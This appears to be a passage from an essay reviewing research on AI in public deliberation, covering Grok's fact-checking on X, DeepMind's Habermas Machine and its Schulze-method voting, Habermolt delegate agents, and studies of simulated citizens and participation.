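The practical case for Grok is stronger than the theoretical one. Of the 29,294 posts that Wack and Warren analysed, only 3.3% had a displayed Community Note. Half of those notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post, when most of an argument may be over. Grok can also reassure people who wrongly doubt an accurate post, whereas Community Notes cannot display a confirmation. Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true, and a second AI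 model agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts it could assess in a sample.

X could keep Grok's answers fast and reduce its owner's power by making Grok name its sources in every answer, publishing everything added to the requests Grok receives, and letting outside researchers test it on the same questions each week. Offering several bots would also weaken the owner's control, but users already choose between Grok and Perplexity partly according to their party, and they might come to accept only the bot their own side prefers.

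None of these studies measured whether people argue better after Grok replies. X could test this by delaying Grok's replies for an hour in a random half of threads, then scoring what people in both halves wrote during that hour for justification and respect toward counterarguments.

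## Agents that deliberate in people's place

Mediators and delegates reduce the need for people to be present in a discussion, unlike Grok, which joins arguments between people who are already there. A mediator reads what each member of a group has written in private and drafts a statement that all of them might accept, so the members don't have to talk to each other. A delegate writes the opinion itself on behalf of someone who is absent. The best-known mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher whose work also underlies the DQI. Habermolt, a public website, uses a similar procedure but has AI agents take the participants' place.

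### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Most worked in groups of five and spent about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person writes a private opinion with reasons, 65 words long on average.
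2. An LLM reads all the opinions and writes a number of candidate statements for the group.
3. A second LLM, the reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software treats the predictions as votes and shows the group the candidates that do best.
5. People rank these candidates themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person writes a private critique of the winner. The LLMs use the critiques to produce revised statements, and people rank those too.
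7. People choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The researchers made both LLMs by fine-tuning Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, on earlier participants' rankings and ratings. The fine-tuned Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger, newer model that had only been given instructions. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the developers attribute most of the statements' popularity to the simulated election in steps 3 and 4.

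### An election with three statements and five voters

The machine can count the votes by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose it has written three statements about Market Street: close it every Saturday (Close), close it for four Saturdays as a trial and count the shops' takings (Trial), and keep it open and add a crossing (Open). Five residents, including Amir, who has small children, rank the statements.

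| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Close | Trial | Open |
| Amir | Close | Trial | Open |
| Priya | Trial | Open | Close |
| Owen | Open | Trial | Close |
| Mrs Hale | Open | Trial | Close |

Three of the five prefer Trial to Close, and a different three prefer it to Open. Trial wins because it beats both alternatives. If only first choices counted, it would come last with one vote.

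Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose Owen and Mrs Hale put Trial last, so that their ranking is Open, Close, Trial. Now Close beats Trial by 4 to 1, Trial beats Open by 3 to 2, and Open beats Close by 3 to 2. The Schulze method resolves such circles by also counting indirect wins. A path from one statement to another is a chain of wins, and it is only as strong as its weakest win:

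strength of a path = smallest number of votes for any win along it

X ranks above Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X.

| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close and Trial | Close → Trial: 4 | Trial → Open → Close: 3 | Close is ahead |
| Trial and Open | Trial → Open: 3 | Open → Close → Trial: 3 | Tie |
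| Open and Close | Open → Close: 3 | Close → Trial → Open: 3 | Tie |

Trial drops out because Close is ahead of it, and Close and Open tie for first place. With three statements and five voters, a circle always ends in a tie, which the organisers would have to break, perhaps by drawing lots. In larger groups, a circle can still produce a single winner.

The example also shows how people could manipulate the result. If Owen and Mrs Hale prefer a trial to a closure, their false ranking has replaced a guaranteed second choice with an even chance of their first choice or their last. Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that the machine relies on people being sincere, and that people might learn to influence it through repeated use. They could do this through their written opinions as well as their rankings, because the reward model predicts from what they write.

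The method's advantage is that near-copies of a statement do not split its support. An LLM can easily write three slightly reworded versions of Trial, and in an election that counted only first choices, they would split the same voters.

### The machine and human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of about six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers accounted for length.

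This is a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals and had no critique round to improve their drafts. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Speed is a more important advantage. The machine needs seconds where the mediators needed several minutes, and no human could combine a thousand opinions in a short session.

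People's critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases, but this might only be because they had spent more time working on it. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine produced some of the revisions without using the critiques. People ranked those revisions lower.

Agreement within the groups also rose by an average of about 8 points, measured as the percentage of a group on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises this figure by 40 points, so the average increase is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. Agreement did not change in 75 comparison groups, where people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator.

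However, the comparison groups could not reply to each other, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine works better than an ordinary discussion. In an exploratory analysis, groups that had preferred the human mediator's statement converged similarly. The quality of the joint statement may therefore matter more than whether an AI wrote it.

In a further test, 200 people who were demographically representative of the United Kingdom met online for three weekly sessions. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction in which groups' opinions moved. But the estimate pointed towards a link (0.11, with a standard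 error of 0.07), so the test cannot rule one out.

### Whether deliberation should aim at agreement

The machine selects statements by how much approval they are likely to get. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but sees problems with using it to generate consensus, including what kind of agreement this produces and whose moral views it includes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises the argument as saying that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus, and that he thought people need some consensus before they can deliberate at all. Other readers of Habermas think he did treat agreement as the goal of communication, but the practical objection does not depend on which reading is right.

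If the machine proposed "We all want a town centre that is safe for children and good for business," Ruth, Owen and Mrs Hale could all rank it first. The statement would succeed by the machine's standard but leave out the only thing they disagree about, which is how much trade the town should risk for the children's safety.

The developers reply that common ground need not mean a shared opinion. A group can endorse a statement that describes where its members disagree, or accept one because the process was fair. This is reasonable, and there is some evidence that the machine does not simply drop dissent. Tessler and colleagues used software to place each text on a line between the two sides of a question. Minorities made up 29% of each group on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. But this measures only which way a statement leans,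 and a statement can lean towards Mrs Hale's side without mentioning deliveries, the reason she would give.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects more to how people take part. They write and vote alone while the machine connects their views, which leaves them in a secondary role. Participants also did not choose the questions, which an LLM wrote. The researchers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, which may have excluded some of the disputes that most need deliberation.

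Tessler and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that a fair voting rule does not guarantee a fair process. The reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or whose views were rare in its training data, and a wrong prediction has the same effect as a miscounted vote. The list of candidate statements can also be unfair, because the machine avoided only exact duplicates and did nothing to ensure that the list covered the range of opinions. The developers suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct any errors.

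Correction gets harder as groups grow. For a town of 1,000 participants, the developers propose 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, then combine the ten results into one. People could check the statement at each level, which they could not do with a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But a minority's view could be lost as statements are combined. If 100 people share a worry but each sits at a different table, every table may leave it out as one person's concern, and it would never reach the next level.

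Zaghouani proposes letting people trace each clause of a statement to the opinions behind it, challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and veto the result. Each statement would also have to list the conflicts that remain. These requirements are sensible for any mediator, but they would take up more of participants' time, which the mediator was supposed to save.

### Agents that join while their users are away

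Even with a mediator, people have to write, rank and criticise. Habermolt removes most of this work by having an AI agent represent each user, who can read and change whatever the agent writes. It differs in this from Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit where autonomous AI agents post and form communities while humans watch. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on Habermolt's first 140 deliberations, in which 159 agents contributed 2,404 opinions.

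An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes in a text file that serves as its memory. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method then picks the winner from the agents' rankings. Deliberations have no rounds; when an agent adds a statement, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner, and all of this can happen without the user's knowledge.

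Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about the topic. Without that interview, the agent might misjudge their views. Suppose Mrs Hale has told her agent that she runs a bakery and worries about costs. When a deliberation on closing Market Street opens, the agent might conclude that she opposes the closure. It never asked about deliveries, so it doesn't know that she would accept the closure if vans could deliver until ten.

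### Whose opinion the agent writes

To look for signs of this problem, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were. Software turned each opinion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Opinions | Average similarity |
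|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt | 766 | 0.745 |
| On software outside Habermolt | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues call a memory substantial if it reaches 200 characters, or about 35 words, and all but one of the agents met that threshold. But 35 words are hardly enough to record anyone's views on technical safety governance. An agent with so little information has to rely on what the LLM would write by default.

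More notes alone may not solve this, since opinions from agents with longer memories were slightly more similar to the other opinions (a correlation of 0.15). Interviews on the topic look more promising, but the evidence comes from only 33 opinions. People who sit through an interview may also already have more distinctive views, or may have chosen topics on which people differ more.

Variety is also only an indirect sign of accuracy, because fifty agents could write fifty different opinions and misrepresent all their users. Researchers could test accuracy directly by having users write their own opinion before they see the agent's, then judge how well the two match.

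Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations. Two LLMs judged how well each statement represented the agents' opinions and profiles, compared with a statement an LLM had written in a single pass. The two LLMs also rated how concrete each statement was, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

| Method | Preferred to the single-pass statement | Concreteness (1–5) |
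|---|---|---|
| Habermolt | 62% and 93% | 2.2 and 1.5 |
| One LLM told to be specific | 26% and 87% | 3.9 and 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that designers must choose between statements that represent everyone and statements a council could act on. This is plausible, since each added detail gives someone a reason to object. But the second judge rated the specific statements almost as representative as Habermolt's, so the size of the trade-off depends heavily on which LLM judges the statements. The researchers did not ask the users whether the statements represented them.

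### Who checks the agents

Only eight of the 91 users whose Habermolt agent had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked, and the count does not show which. The difference matters because Habermolt's main safeguard is that users catch their agents' mistakes, which works only if they look.

Each week, the site emails each user about the recent action by their agent that an LLM judged most likely to misrepresent them. If Mrs Hale follows the link and corrects the opinion on Market Street, the correction usually enters the agent's memory and affects what it writes later, but it doesn't change what the agent has already written elsewhere. If the agent has also opposed a closure of Station Road for the same mistaken reason, she has to find that opinion herself. This work increases as the agent joins more deliberations.

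The site also cannot distinguish users who edit an opinion to correct an error from those who have changed their minds. Low and colleagues suggest asking users why they made the edit, which would also help show whether they learn anything from deliberations they did not attend.

### Simulated citizens

Building agents from demographic data instead of interviews is a cheaper way to replace participants, for example to preview how a public would debate a policy. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested whether such agents express the opinions of the people they represent. The researchers gave LLMs 640 profiles of fictional Koreans and compared the models' choices on eight policy questions with national survey results. For four of the questions, the table shows the percentage of GPT-6-sol's answers that favoured one of two options.

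| Option | No profile | Demographics only | Full profile | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the environment before growth | 100 | 95 | 90 | 68 |
| Support renewable energy technology before recycling | 100 | 76 | 12 | 51 |
| Promote flexible work before raising parental-leave pay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Loosen income limits on housing loans before reserving homes for young families | 49 | 97 | 98 | 53 |
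| Average gap from the survey, all eight questions | 41 | 30 | 31 | |

Giving the agents a life story did not improve their average accuracy beyond what demographics had achieved, and on renewable energy it moved them from one extreme to the other. When the survey showed that one group favoured an option more than another, the agents matched the direction of the difference in only 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

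The agents were also too uniform within groups. When they answered the original questionnaire, two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. A simulated consultation would therefore miss people who disagree with others in their group.

### Why the agents change sides

The researchers then had the agents debate in groups of six, three on each side. Over three rounds, 35% to 50% changed position, and they responded to one another more as the debate went on. This resembled deliberation, but in five of the six models the groups ended with nearly the same split when each agent could see only its own earlier contributions. Much of the movement therefore did not depend on hearing anyone else.

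A group's initial opinions also made little difference to where it ended up. On six of seven questions, groups finished close together whether they began unanimous for one option, unanimous for the other or evenly divided. They usually finished on the side that most of the agents had chosen in the survey. The agents seem to drift towards the model's default position, although the researchers did not establish why.

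Part of the explanation is how the agents treat their own words. The researchers showed agents an argument against their current position and varied the source it was attributed to. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own. In every model, fewer agents switched when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. Discounting an argument because another participant made it is the opposite of what deliberation requires.

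The scores for discussion quality did not reflect any of this. Debates scored 1.98 for justification, on a scale from 0 to 3, when nobody changed sides and 1.94 when 47% did. Agents that could not see the others' contributions scored at least as high as the debating agents on justification, respect and appeals to the common good. The DQI and similar schemes assess what speakers say. It is reasonable to assume that human speakers have also heard each other, but researchers have to test this separately with LLMs.

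The study also compared agents with a real deliberation. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The researchers built 498 agents per model from survey respondents' records. Initial support among the agents ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the debate, most agents in all six models favored stopping construction, the opposite of the human panel's conclusion.

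The researchers gave each agent only its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, along with short summaries in place of the panel's expert presentations. The result is therefore weak evidence about delegates that have interviewed their users at length. A more relevant finding for such delegates is that far fewer agents changed sides when given a one-line reminder of their starting position. A delegate without such a reminder may drift towards the model's default position, while one with it may hold its user's position whatever the others argue. Mrs Hale would listen and perhaps change her mind, and neither delegate reproduces that.

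The researchers suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments, since their agents produced varied reasons on both sides. People could then read the arguments and judge them for themselves. The study had no benchmark for whether real citizens would raise these arguments.

### Who would want to take part

Agents could also affect which humans join. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* that people are less willing to join a deliberation that AI runs. When their 1,850 German participants read that humans would do a task such as summarising contributions, 47.4% of answers expressed willingness to take part, compared with 40.0% when AI would do it. The share expecting a good deliberation fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. This "AI penalty" is small for the average person, at about 0.15 standard deviations of willingness. It depended on people's views of AI,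 but not on their views of technology in general.

Among the 761 people who at least once showed no interest in an AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" that would cut across differences in education and social background.

The experiment did not mention delegates, which could raise or lower participation. Someone who distrusts an AI that summarises a debate would probably distrust one that speaks for them even more. But a delegate also removes the main obstacle to taking part, which is time, and might attract people who would never attend a meeting. Only an experiment that offered people a delegate could show which effect is larger.

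### What delegates could add, and what people would lose

The strongest argument for delegates is that most people already take no part in public deliberation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that many residents affected by local government decisions lack the time or resources to follow them, and suggests that agents familiar with their preferences could attend meetings for them. If 40 of a town's 20,000 adults come to a meeting about Market Street, the shopkeepers who work on Saturdays and the parents of small children may be missing. A delegate that reported an absent shopkeeper's point about deliveries would improve the discussion, even if it put the point clumsily.

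Many delegates are riskier than one. Suppose 400 delegates join the 40 people, and the residents they represent are evenly divided. If one in ten of those who want the street open has an agent that wrongly supports the closure, the delegates favor closure by 220 to 180, a lead as large as the whole human audience. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but errors that come from an LLM's default opinion all favor the same side. Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort decisions "while creating the appearance of broad participation".

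Delegation also creates a detailed record of people's politics. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists surveillance, manipulation and the replacement of citizens' judgment among the concerns about "digital twins", models that imitate a particular person or group. The paper's own system imitates lawmakers using their public records, so it needs no data from citizens.

Deliberation is supposed to change people as well as count their opinions, so even a perfectly accurate delegate would deprive its user of part of its benefit. On Habermolt, the agents do most of the deliberating. Mrs Hale might learn from the final statement that the closure is about children walking to the library, but she would not have heard Ruth explain it or had to answer her. Ruth would have argued with a text, and could not have learned anything from it about the bakery that Mrs Hale did not think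 to mention in an interview. Mediators already cause some of this loss. A commentary in Communications of the ACM argues that wide use of the Habermas Machine could undermine key benefits of deliberation, and its developers accept that people who never meet have less chance to build trust and empathy.

It is also unclear who is responsible for what a delegate writes. If Mrs Hale's agent accepts a trial and the others plan around that, they may feel betrayed when she objects, although she never agreed to it herself. People can question a councillor and vote for someone else, but they cannot hold an agent responsible, and its user may not have read what it wrote.

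These drawbacks matter most when a delegate replaces someone who would otherwise have come, and least when that person would otherwise have said nothing. A council could therefore use delegates to bring absent people's reasons into a discussion. It could label the delegates' contributions, exclude them from any count until the user has confirmed them, and have the agent relay objections to the user. If Ruth asked whether deliveries until ten would be enough, Mrs Hale could answer in her own words between customers. An agent used this way is more like the chatbots that prepare people for a discussion than a substitute for the person.

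A delegate should also do better than simpler ways of reaching people. Mrs Hale could write two sentences on a card by her till, and the words would certainly be her own. A council could test whether delegates do better by offering each absent resident, at random, a card, an autonomous delegate or a delegate that needs their confirmation. It could then compare how many respond, whether they agree with what was submitted in their name, and whether they can state a reason that someone on the other side gave.
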